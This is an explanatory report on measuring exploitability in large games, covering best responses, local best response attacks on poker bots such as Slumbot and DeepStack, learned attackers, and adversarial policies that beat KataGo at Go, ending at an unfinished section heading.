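# Upper bounds on exploitability in games too large to solve

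## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to be exploitable?

The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average result against the strongest possible opponent falls below the result that perfect play would guarantee. A strategy with zero exploitability is optimal, because no opponent can push its average result below that guarantee. Researchers use the measure mostly for programs that play two-player games such as poker, because a tournament win only shows that a program beat the rivals that entered. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly for a small game but not for no-limit Texas hold'em, Go or StarCraft, so anyone who claims that a program is hard to beat in those games has to argue for an upper bound instead.

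### Games, strategies and hidden information

In game theory, a game is a formal description of who moves when, what each player knows at that point, and what each player receives at the end. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) traces the theory to a suggestion by Émile Borel in 1921 and John von Neumann's work on parlour games in 1928. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

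A game that unfolds over time can be represented as a tree. Each point in the tree is a history, the full sequence of moves so far, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff. In chess or Go, both players see everything, so the player to move knows exactly where in the tree she is. In poker, a player with two kings cannot tell the history in which her opponent holds two aces from the one in which he holds a seven and a two. Those histories belong to the same information set, the set of all histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands in a 52-card deck, so one public sequence of bets in Texas hold'em can correspond to as many as 1,326 information sets for each player.

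A strategy is a complete plan that gives a probability to each available action at every information set. The probabilities must be the same throughout an information set because the player cannot tell the situations in it apart. A strategy that never randomises is called pure, and one that does is called mixed. Mixing matters in poker because opponents soon learn to fold to a player who bets only her good hands.

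### What perfect play guarantees

Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors has to announce her strategy before the other chooses his. If she announces rock, he plays paper and wins. But if she announces that she will play each move with probability one third, he can expect to win only as often as he loses, whatever he plays, so announcing her strategy doesn't put her at a disadvantage.

Von Neumann proved that this holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write u₁(σ₁, σ₂) for player 1's average payoff when the players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂. His minimax theorem is the equation

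v₁ = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Player 1 announces first on the left and player 2 announces first on the right, but the result is the same. Player 1's game value is v₁, and player 2's is v₂ = −v₁. These values need not be zero. For example, the second player has an advantage simply from position in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards that Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) used in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*.

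The other standard description of perfect play comes from John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which considers lists of strategies, one for each player. One list counters another if each strategy in the first earns its player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. A list that counters itself is an equilibrium point, now better known as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. He also noted that in two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. In these games, at least, "equilibrium strategy" and "optimal strategy" mean the same thing.

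A best response is the strategy that wins the most against a given fixed strategy. Because the opponent's strategy is fixed, the responding player can treat the opponent's moves as chance events, which leaves a problem with a single decision-maker. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues describe the textbook method in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. It works from the ends of the game tree back to the start. At each ending, the computer weights the payoff by the probability that the opponent and the cards would lead there. Where the opponent or chance moves, it adds up the results from below. Where the responding player moves, it keeps the action with the highest total for the information set as a whole. The calculation therefore uses the opponent's exact strategy but not knowledge of his cards. It visits every state in the game, which makes it impractical for large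 games.

### Putting a number on the weakness

With these pieces the definition is short. For a strategy σ₁ in the first seat, let b₂(σ₁) be a best response from the second. The exploitability of σ₁ is

ε₁(σ₁) = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))

that is, the game value minus what the strategy earns in the worst case. It is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than the value.

The trouble is v₁. In a large game nobody knows it, and finding it is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. Johanson and colleagues get round this by separating a player, who sits in one position, from an agent, which has a strategy for every position. Poker players alternate seats, so it makes sense to add up an agent's exploitability in both:

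[v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))] + [v₂ − u₂(b₁(σ₂), σ₂)]

The game is zero-sum, so v₁ and v₂ cancel. For the same reason −u₁ equals u₂, and what remains is simply the winnings of the two best responses. Half of that is the agent's exploitability per game:

ε(σ) = [u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂)] / 2

If two players play two games and swap seats after the first, each has any seat advantage once, so the pair of games is worth zero to both. However, averaging an agent's exploitability over the two seats can understate how exploitable it is in one of them. Neither seat's exploitability can be negative, so an agent with an average of ε could have an exploitability as high as 2ε in one seat.

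Exploitability figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two, because some papers sum over both seats and others take the average. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls the sum NashConv and defines exploitability as half of it. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average, as this report does. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) give a NashConv of 4.74 for a player who acts at random in Leduc hold'em, so that player's exploitability is 2.37. Exploitability in Texas hold'em is usually measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open the play.

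### An agent that plays too much rock

Suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so the agent's exploitability is the average number of points per game that the best possible opponent wins against it. The average score from always playing rock, always playing paper or always playing scissors can each be calculated in one line.

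| Opponent plays | Against rock (40%) | Against paper (30%) | Against scissors (30%) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Against this agent, paper wins 0.1 a game on average, rock breaks even, and scissors loses 0.1, so paper is the best response. The two seats are identical, so averaging over them doesn't change the result, and the agent's exploitability is 0.1.

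Now suppose that a tester can play only rock and scissors. She plays thousands of games with each and with every mixture of the two, never does better than break even, and reports that she found no weakness. Her report is accurate but worthless as reassurance, because it shows only that the agent's exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every strategy in every game.

A colleague who can play paper does better, winning 0.1 a game. This proves a lower bound of 0.1 on the agent's exploitability. He doesn't need to know how the agent works or whether another opponent could win more, and no later discovery can lower this bound.

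An upper bound is the claim that no opponent wins more than a given amount on average. The whole table proves such a bound, but the result for paper alone does not. Any opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with some probabilities, so her average result is a weighted average of 0, 0.1 and −0.1, which cannot exceed 0.1. Three rows are therefore enough to cover infinitely many opponents. The table is a certificate, meaning an object that proves an upper bound and that anyone can check. Without the row for paper, it would not prove any upper bound, even if the other two rows were correct.

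A lower bound on exploitability is a claim that some opponent does at least that well against the agent, while an upper bound is a claim that no opponent does better. An exact best response provides both, but only because the method that found it ruled out every better alternative. Timbers and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed agent, and they claim only a lower bound because the attacker may not be a best response.

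Testing an agent against a perfect player does not measure its exploitability either. The perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move a third of the time, so she breaks even against both the 40% rock agent and an agent that always plays rock, which has an exploitability of 1. In richer games perfect play does punish some mistakes, but it can win much less than a best response would. When Timbers and colleagues played a nearly optimal Leduc strategy against a weak agent that had learned by trial and error, it won 0.72 a game, while a best response would have won about 2.4.

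### Win-or-lose games

In poker, losses vary in size, and so does exploitability. Go has no such gradations if the margin of victory doesn't count. Under rules that exclude draws and endless repetition, a theorem Ernst Zermelo published in 1913 implies that one colour can force a win, although nobody has proved which for the full-sized board.

A fixed, deterministic agent always answers the same position with the same move, so an opponent who knows the program can plan the entire game in advance. For each seat the agent can take, either some sequence of moves beats it or none does. In the seat that loses under perfect play, such a sequence exists even against an optimal agent. In the other seat, it exists only if the agent has a defect. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the averaged formula gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for an agent without that defect and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for an agent with it,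 and no value in between is possible. Beating a deterministic Go program with both colours therefore proves it imperfect, but beating it with one colour does not, because that colour might be the one that wins under perfect play.

Exploitability is a coarse measure here. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Programs that randomise can have intermediate values, because the best opponent may beat them only some of the time. The researchers conclude that in large games like chess the exact figure would not be useful even if someone could compute it, and they propose measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a winning line. In their chess trial, the attacker learned to beat a program saved after 50,000 training batches, but none saved after 100,000 or more. They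 guess that the attacker, which started from nothing, never won early on and so had no successes to learn from. If so, the result partly reflects the attacker's limits, though the program's growing strength may also have contributed.

### Exploitable by whom?

Waugh and colleagues describe exploitability as what an opponent who knows the strategy can gain, but real opponents seldom know it. Someone who meets the 40% rock agent for the first time has to notice its slight bias. Even if she guesses right and plays only paper, her result in each game has a standard deviation of about 0.83 points, so it takes some 280 games before her winnings are two standard errors above zero. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and a human opponent will see almost none of them in a lifetime. An agent can therefore be badly exploitable in principle without a realistic opponent being able to find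 a weakness to exploit.

An attacker's knowledge of the agent affects lower and upper bounds differently. If an attacker needed the agent's source code to win, his lower bound is sound, but an opponent without the code might not be able to win as much. An upper bound also holds against opponents who know less, because they cannot win more. This makes upper bounds attractive, but they may guard against an opponent the agent will never face. The evidence partly supports this objection. Johanson and colleagues measured the worst case of more than three dozen strategies for limit Texas hold'em and found that a better worst case did not always mean better tournament results.

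Exploiting an opponent and being hard to exploit are sometimes conflicting aims. The opponent who switches to all paper gains 0.1 points a game, but while she does so, she is exploitable for a full point by anyone who plays scissors. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) report a less obvious case in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used a language model to write game-playing programs and compared the programs in tournaments across more than 400 games, but measured exploitability in only three small ones. One component tried to infer an opponent's hidden cards or dice from her actions. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's dice, a bluffing game. Their explanation is that a worst-case opponent can choose actions that mislead a program that draws such inferences.

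## Why does a failed attack not show that an agent is safe?

When an attacker wins little or nothing from an agent, the agent may be strong, the attacker may be weak, or the tester may have played too few games for luck to average out. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Poker researchers have encountered all three, mostly with an attacker called local best response (LBR), which Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

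LBR was designed for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where computing an exact best response is infeasible. A hand has up to four rounds of betting. The first comes after each player receives two private cards, and the others follow the appearance of three public cards, then a fourth, then a fifth. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet), or raise by almost any amount up to her whole stack, which is 200 big blinds in the standard research version. If there is no bet to match, she can check (pass without betting) or bet.

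### How local best response chooses a bet

LBR plays ordinary hands against the agent, except that it can look up how likely the agent would be to take each action with each possible pair of private cards. It uses these probabilities to track the agent's range, which is the probability of each hand the agent might hold. At the start, every hand that shares no cards with LBR's own is equally likely. After each of the agent's actions, LBR applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with it, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. If two hands were equally likely, and the agent bets 80% of the time with the first and 20% with the second, a bet makes the first hand four times as likely as the second. The range is exact because it is computed from the agent's own strategy.

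When it is LBR's turn, it gives each action a value in chips, with folding worth zero. Let w be the chance that LBR's hand would win a showdown, averaged over the agent's range and every way the remaining public cards could fall. Then

U(call) = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

For a bet of size a, LBR first adds up the probability f that the agent would fold. The hands that the agent would not fold make up a new range, usually a stronger one, against which LBR has a new chance w′ of winning. The value of the bet is

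U(bet a) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + a)]

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is no bet to match, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Now suppose the agent folds to a 10-chip bet 60% of the time, and LBR wins 25% of the showdowns when the agent calls. Betting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so LBR bets. On average, LBR gains 6 chips from the agent's folds and loses 1 from its calls.

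Both formulas value each action as if the players would then check or call until the showdown, which is usually false. But this cannot make the final score too high, because the formulas are used only to choose LBR's moves, and the score is the average number of chips LBR wins in actual play. LBR always follows some legal strategy, and no legal strategy can win more on average than a best response. A bad assumption therefore lowers the score.

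### One bot, many scores

Lisý and Bowling first tested LBR against a player who always calls. The best response to this player is to wait for the last public card and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and three quarters of those bets win, so the profit is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand, or 50,000 mbb/h. LBR won nothing when it could only fold or call. It won 34,000 mbb/h when it could also bet the pot or go all-in in any round, 49,000 when it could bet only from the third round on, and the full 50,000 when it could bet only in the last round. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, so when it is allowed to bet early, it can commit its chips before it has seen all the cards.

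The same thing happened with serious programs. Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1, which had all entered the Annual Computer Poker Competition, group similar hands together to make the game small enough to solve. A fourth bot, Full Cards, distinguishes every hand but considers only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. It played with a smaller stack of 100 big blinds. The table gives LBR's average winnings in mbb/h. In the last two rows, LBR had to check or call throughout the first two rounds.

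| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The 56 bet sizes run from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. LBR won 619 from Hyperborean when it could use them all from the first round, and 5,062, about eight times as much, when it had to wait until a later round. Lisý and Bowling attribute this to LBR's greedy play. It bets big while it still has little information about the agent's hand, or it makes the agent fold while the pot is still small. Adding bet sizes can also reduce LBR's winnings. It won more from Slumbot with two sizes than with 56, which could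 never happen with an exact best response.

Both of Hyperborean's scores are valid lower bounds, but the larger one makes the smaller one redundant. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/h, so each of the three competition programs would lose less to its worst opponent by always folding than by playing its own strategy. This weakness was not visible in their tournament results. Every match among the top three programs of 2016, two of which were Slumbot and Act1, was decided by less than 24 mbb/h.

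These scores are lower bounds, so they can't show which program is more exploitable. The program with the lower score may have a weakness that LBR missed. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable in their experiments, and its highest score is lower than Slumbot's. But when LBR could use 56 bet sizes in all rounds, it won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

LBR can lose heavily to a bot with a known weakness, as it did against Full Cards. When LBR could use only the same four actions as the bot, it lost 536 mbb/h, even though Lisý and Bowling calculated that an exact best response within those actions wins 90. When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. Full Cards has no strategy for the added sizes and has to treat each one as the nearest size it has a strategy for, a step that researchers call translation. LBR also profited from this mismatch with fewer sizes,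 winning 1,849 with just the smallest legal bet, three multiples of the pot and all-in.

### DeepStack's clean record

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) reported the best-known failure of LBR in *DeepStack*, a paper about their program of the same name. DeepStack calculates its strategy afresh at each decision instead of looking it up. LBR lost to it in all four settings that they tried:

- 428 mbb/h when LBR could only fold or call
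- 383 with a pot-sized bet or all-in available in the last two rounds
- 775 with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds
- 602 with 56 bet sizes in the second round only

The researchers wrote that this meant either that DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or that finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search.

The first two settings are weak evidence, because LBR also lost to Full Cards there, by 424 and 536, even though Full Cards is exploitable for at least 2,403. The other two are stronger evidence, because LBR won 2,403 and 1,008 from Full Cards there and also won heavily from the competition programs. DeepStack doesn't seem to share the weaknesses LBR exploited in the other programs, but it could still have weaknesses that LBR is too crude to exploit.

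Three years later, *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) described a new version of DeepStack. It made similar opening decisions to the original, and its two main neural networks had smaller errors. LBR, which could only fold or call, lost to it by 536 mbb/h. But the new version lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/h over 150,000 hands.

Slumbot doesn't adapt to its opponents, and LBR had won thousands from an earlier version of it. But an optimal strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent when the players alternate seats. If the loss of 63 was real, the rebuilt DeepStack had an exploitability of at least 63, and LBR had detected none of it. The original DeepStack could be better than the copy, but the published results don't let anyone test it against the copy's opponents.

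The same team's improved program, Supremus, beat LBR by 951 and Slumbot by 176. Zarick and colleagues describe the first result as lower exploitability, but LBR's lower bound on exploitability is zero whether it loses by 536 or by 951. The size of the loss shows how well each program punishes LBR's mistakes, and a program can do that well while making serious mistakes of its own.

### How many hands are enough?

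The rebuilt DeepStack's loss to Slumbot may have been due to chance. Zarick and colleagues report it as 63 ± 40, where 40 is one standard error, so the result is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 141 to a win of 15. If the two programs were equally strong, the rebuilt DeepStack would still lose by 63 or more in about 6% of matches of that length. Supremus's win over Slumbot is four standard errors from zero and much harder to attribute to chance. In the other poker papers in this section, the number after the ± sign gives a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide as one standard error.

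Measuring a win rate in poker takes many hands because a few large pots dominate the results. DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 ± 220 mbb/h, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb/h a sizeable win rate, but with that much variation, it would take about 900,000 hands for that rate to be two standard errors above zero. Moravčík and colleagues note that even the 80,000 hands professionals played against the program Claudico in 2015 may not be enough to separate players of clearly different skill.

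Moravčík and colleagues removed some of the luck with a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much each deal of the cards, and each random choice by the program, helped or hurt a player, and subtracts the estimate. These corrections average to zero, so they don't bias the result even if the estimates are poor. AIVAT changed DeepStack's result against the professionals from 492 ± 220 mbb/h to 486 ± 40. With that much less noise, about 30,000 hands would be enough to detect a win rate of 50. The correction can also change who seems to be ahead. The top-ranked professional won 515 mbb/h from DeepStack in actual chips over 3,000 hands, but after the correction DeepStack was ahead by 70 ± 119.

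A lower bound from a match also holds only with some level of confidence, because of sampling error. LBR won 3,302 ± 122 from Act1, so Lisý and Bowling claim an exploitability above 3,180 with 97.5% confidence. A tester who reports the highest score from several settings should be a little more cautious, because that score is more likely to be inflated by luck. This hardly matters for the competition programs, since LBR won thousands from them.

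LBR's best result against DeepStack was −383 ± 219. Even the top of that interval is well below zero, so luck doesn't explain the failure. More hands would only have given a more precise estimate of LBR's losses, so learning more about DeepStack would have required a better attacker.

### An attacker that learns

LBR relies on a poker rule of thumb about the rest of the hand. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network that learns from play against the fixed agent. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game by simulating many continuations.

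Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden situation, such as the agent's private cards in poker, from the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The agent's moves then come from its own strategy, while the attacker's moves come from a formula that favours promising moves and moves the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the attacker's result from there, and the algorithm uses this to update its estimates of the moves that led to that position. After many simulations, the attacker chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final results of the games.

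If the agent is too slow to query thousands of times, the search can use an approximation of it. A poor approximation makes the attacker weaker, but the attacker's score still comes from games against the real agent, so it remains a lower bound on exploitability.

In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare the attacker with an exact best response. They made test opponents with CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays against itself repeatedly and its average strategy approaches an optimal one. They stopped the program after ten rounds so that the strategies still had weaknesses. Across small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard, the attacker won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a best response would. In limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, a player who acts at random has an exploitability of 4,400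 mbb/h. Against that player, the learned attacker won 3,980 mbb/h and LBR won 2,845.

These are good results, but researchers most need such an attacker for strong agents in large games, where nobody can check its accuracy. Timbers and colleagues also note that when exploitability is close to zero, a small absolute error is a large percentage error.

Researchers attacked two Go agents that they had trained using the method of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games through self-play. The attacker won roughly 20% of its games against one agent and 40% against the other. They then trained the attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero searching only one continuation per move and finally against AlphaZero searching 800. The attacker trained this way won about 90% of its games. If it played each colour equally often, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, then a 40% win rate shows only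 that exploitability is at least zero, while a 90% win rate shows that it is at least 0.8. The attacking algorithm was the same in both cases, and only its training had changed.

Such training takes a lot of computing power. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network, so a tester with fewer chips could easily stop training while the attacker is still losing.

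Unlike a single exploitability figure, a learned attacker's training curve gives some idea of how hard a weakness is to discover, at least for that attacker. In Leduc hold'em, always folding has an exploitability of 1 and a strategy from seven rounds of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01, but the CFR+ strategy was harder for the learned attacker to exploit.

### Looking further ahead

The learned attacker won 1,259 mbb/h against Slumbot using four actions. Timbers and colleagues compared this with LBR's earlier scores of 522 to 4,020 and concluded that LBR's best results depended on tuning by people who knew poker, but the two attackers had played different versions of Slumbot. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý confirmed this with Slumbot's author and, in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021), reran LBR on the newer version. LBR won 1,388 ±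 150, and making it call in the first two rounds no longer helped. The learned attacker therefore did no better than LBR, a simpler attacker, against the same version.

The new attacker, continual depth-limited best response, won 1,774 ± 137. It searches a limited number of moves ahead, using the agent's real strategy for that part of the game. Beyond that point, it uses an estimate of what each player would win if both played perfectly. It repeats this search as the hand goes on, and it needs no new training when it faces a different agent. LBR looks one action ahead and then values the hand as if everyone checked or called.

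Milec and colleagues also tested both attackers in Leduc hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The opponents were strategies that CFR improved with each round of self-play. By round 34, LBR could no longer win anything, although the strategy was still exploitable. If the estimates of perfect play are exact, the depth-limited attacker always wins at least the value of the game, so it cannot fall below zero as LBR does. But it can still win far less than the maximum. Against a random player, it won 74.4% of the possible gain when it looked one action ahead, 96% with three and 97.1% with five.

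Searching deeper usually finds a stronger attack, but not always. A deeper search can find an early mistake and steer the game towards it, missing a bigger mistake elsewhere. A tester who doubles the search depth and gets a lower score has therefore learned nothing about whether the agent is safe.

An attack can also miss a weakness because its search assumes perfect play beyond its depth limit. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of an opponent who always resigns a few moves after hearing the words "please let me win". If the attacker's search stops even one move before the resignation, it assumes perfect play from then on and finds no benefit in saying the words. The paper's algorithm instead lets each player choose from a short list of complete strategies at the search limit, and the opponent's list includes a model of how that opponent really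 plays. In poker and the guessing game battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents who made mistakes beyond the limit. How well the search can account for a late mistake still depends on whether the attacker's own list includes a strategy that exploits it.

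## What did attacks on superhuman Go programs show?

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though the same opponent loses to novices. It exploited a weakness that a beginner could understand, but that had survived more than 56 million training games KataGo played against itself and three years of use by amateurs and professionals for practice and analysis.

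In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program can play straight from the network or search ahead first. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The researchers estimate that the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman with more than 128 visits.

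### Two ways to beat KataGo

The attackers could only place stones or pass. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least that much. Each attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, as in the experiments of Timbers and colleagues. It used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early versions first, then stronger ones, then ones that used more search, moving on once it was winning often enough.

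A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this rule. Under the computer rules that KataGo followed, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even stones that cannot avoid capture. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. Against KataGo without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games this way. Training the attacker took about 20 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The trick stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 or more visits.

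The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The original attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which a tester could have reported as a perfect defence. But when the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they got a new attacker that won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo didn't search. The patch also created a new weakness. Another attacker learned to set up positions where the best move was to pass, so that the patched program had to make a losing move instead.

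The new attacker also beat KataGo without the patch, and it kept winning when KataGo searched.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

If the attacker played each colour equally often, a 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

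### A ring of stones

The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one analysed game. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, such as capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses one move before the attacker captures the ring.

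Researchers call this a cyclic attack. Without any further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the attack isn't a memorised sequence of moves that works against only one program. Those win rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

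People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, and he still won after giving it nine free stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, including Sai and FineArt.

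The attacking program needed access to KataGo's network to find the weakness, but a person could then exploit it after reading some game records, even in programs whose code is secret. This partly answers the objection that exploitability assumes an opponent with unrealistic knowledge.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

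In the follow-up study *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. The December 2023 network had received a year of adversarial training and never lost to the original attacker. But a newly trained cyclic attacker won 65% of its games against it at 4,096 visits, and another attacker used a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid a move that would repeat an earlier board position. This lets the attacker revive a dead group.

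KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games. Tseng and colleagues trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the May network, and it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. Including the older attacker's earlier training, this took 9% as much computing power as training the May network.

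Their second defence was an arms race. They trained the 2022 KataGo network against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all eight earlier rounds. It was slightly weaker than the original in ordinary play but still far better than any human. But at 4,096 visits it lost 59% of its games to the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against. The researchers also trained two attackers outside the arms race, and both learned cyclic attacks that worked well at 512 visits.

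The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, as do the other vulnerable open programs and probably the closed ones. These networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it hard to judge the safety of a large ring. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played about as well as the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. But when using 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. When using 65,536 visits, it lost 78% to an attacker that had trained against it.

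The table shows how the new attackers performed. It lists the computing power used to train each attacker as a share of what it took to train the defender, including the training of any earlier attacker the researchers started from.

| Defender | New attack | Attacker's computing power | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
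| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, outside attacker 1 | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, outside attacker 2 | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

Adapting the original attacker to the vision transformer took 409 GPU-days. That looks like a lot compared with the transformer's own training because the researchers trained the transformer for only 563 GPU-days.

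### What a successful defence does to the bound

When KataGo is trained to beat a known attacker, the best lower bound on the new network's exploitability drops, often to zero. This could mean that the network has become less exploitable, or only that this particular attack no longer works. Both happened to some extent with KataGo, and the old attacker's win rate doesn't show how much each contributed. The December 2023 network showed no weakness against the original attacker, but newly trained attackers could still exploit it.

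In the arms race, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the defenders they had trained against, which made those defenders look robust. But the ninth attacker later beat every defender from the series, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak attackers had got stuck during training. Similarly, the attacker trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network had won only 27%, despite almost four times as much additional training.

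The best new attacks at 4,096 visits won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of games against successive KataGo networks. This rise doesn't show that KataGo became more exploitable, because the attackers differed in their training as well as their targets.

An overall win rate of 42% proves only that exploitability is at least zero, as does the 40% win rate in Timbers and colleagues' experiments. But if an attacker wins 42% of its games with each colour, some of those wins come from games that the program would never lose with perfect play. This proves a lower bound of 0.42 on exploitability averaged over the two colours.

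None of these experiments gives an upper bound below the maximum of 1, and the researchers don't claim one. Much as Timbers and colleagues did for chess, they suggest measuring the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of its games. But as with exploitability, attacks don't give the bound a developer needs to reassure users. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the computing power it used, while the developer needs to show that it is no lower.

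### Could the attacks run out?

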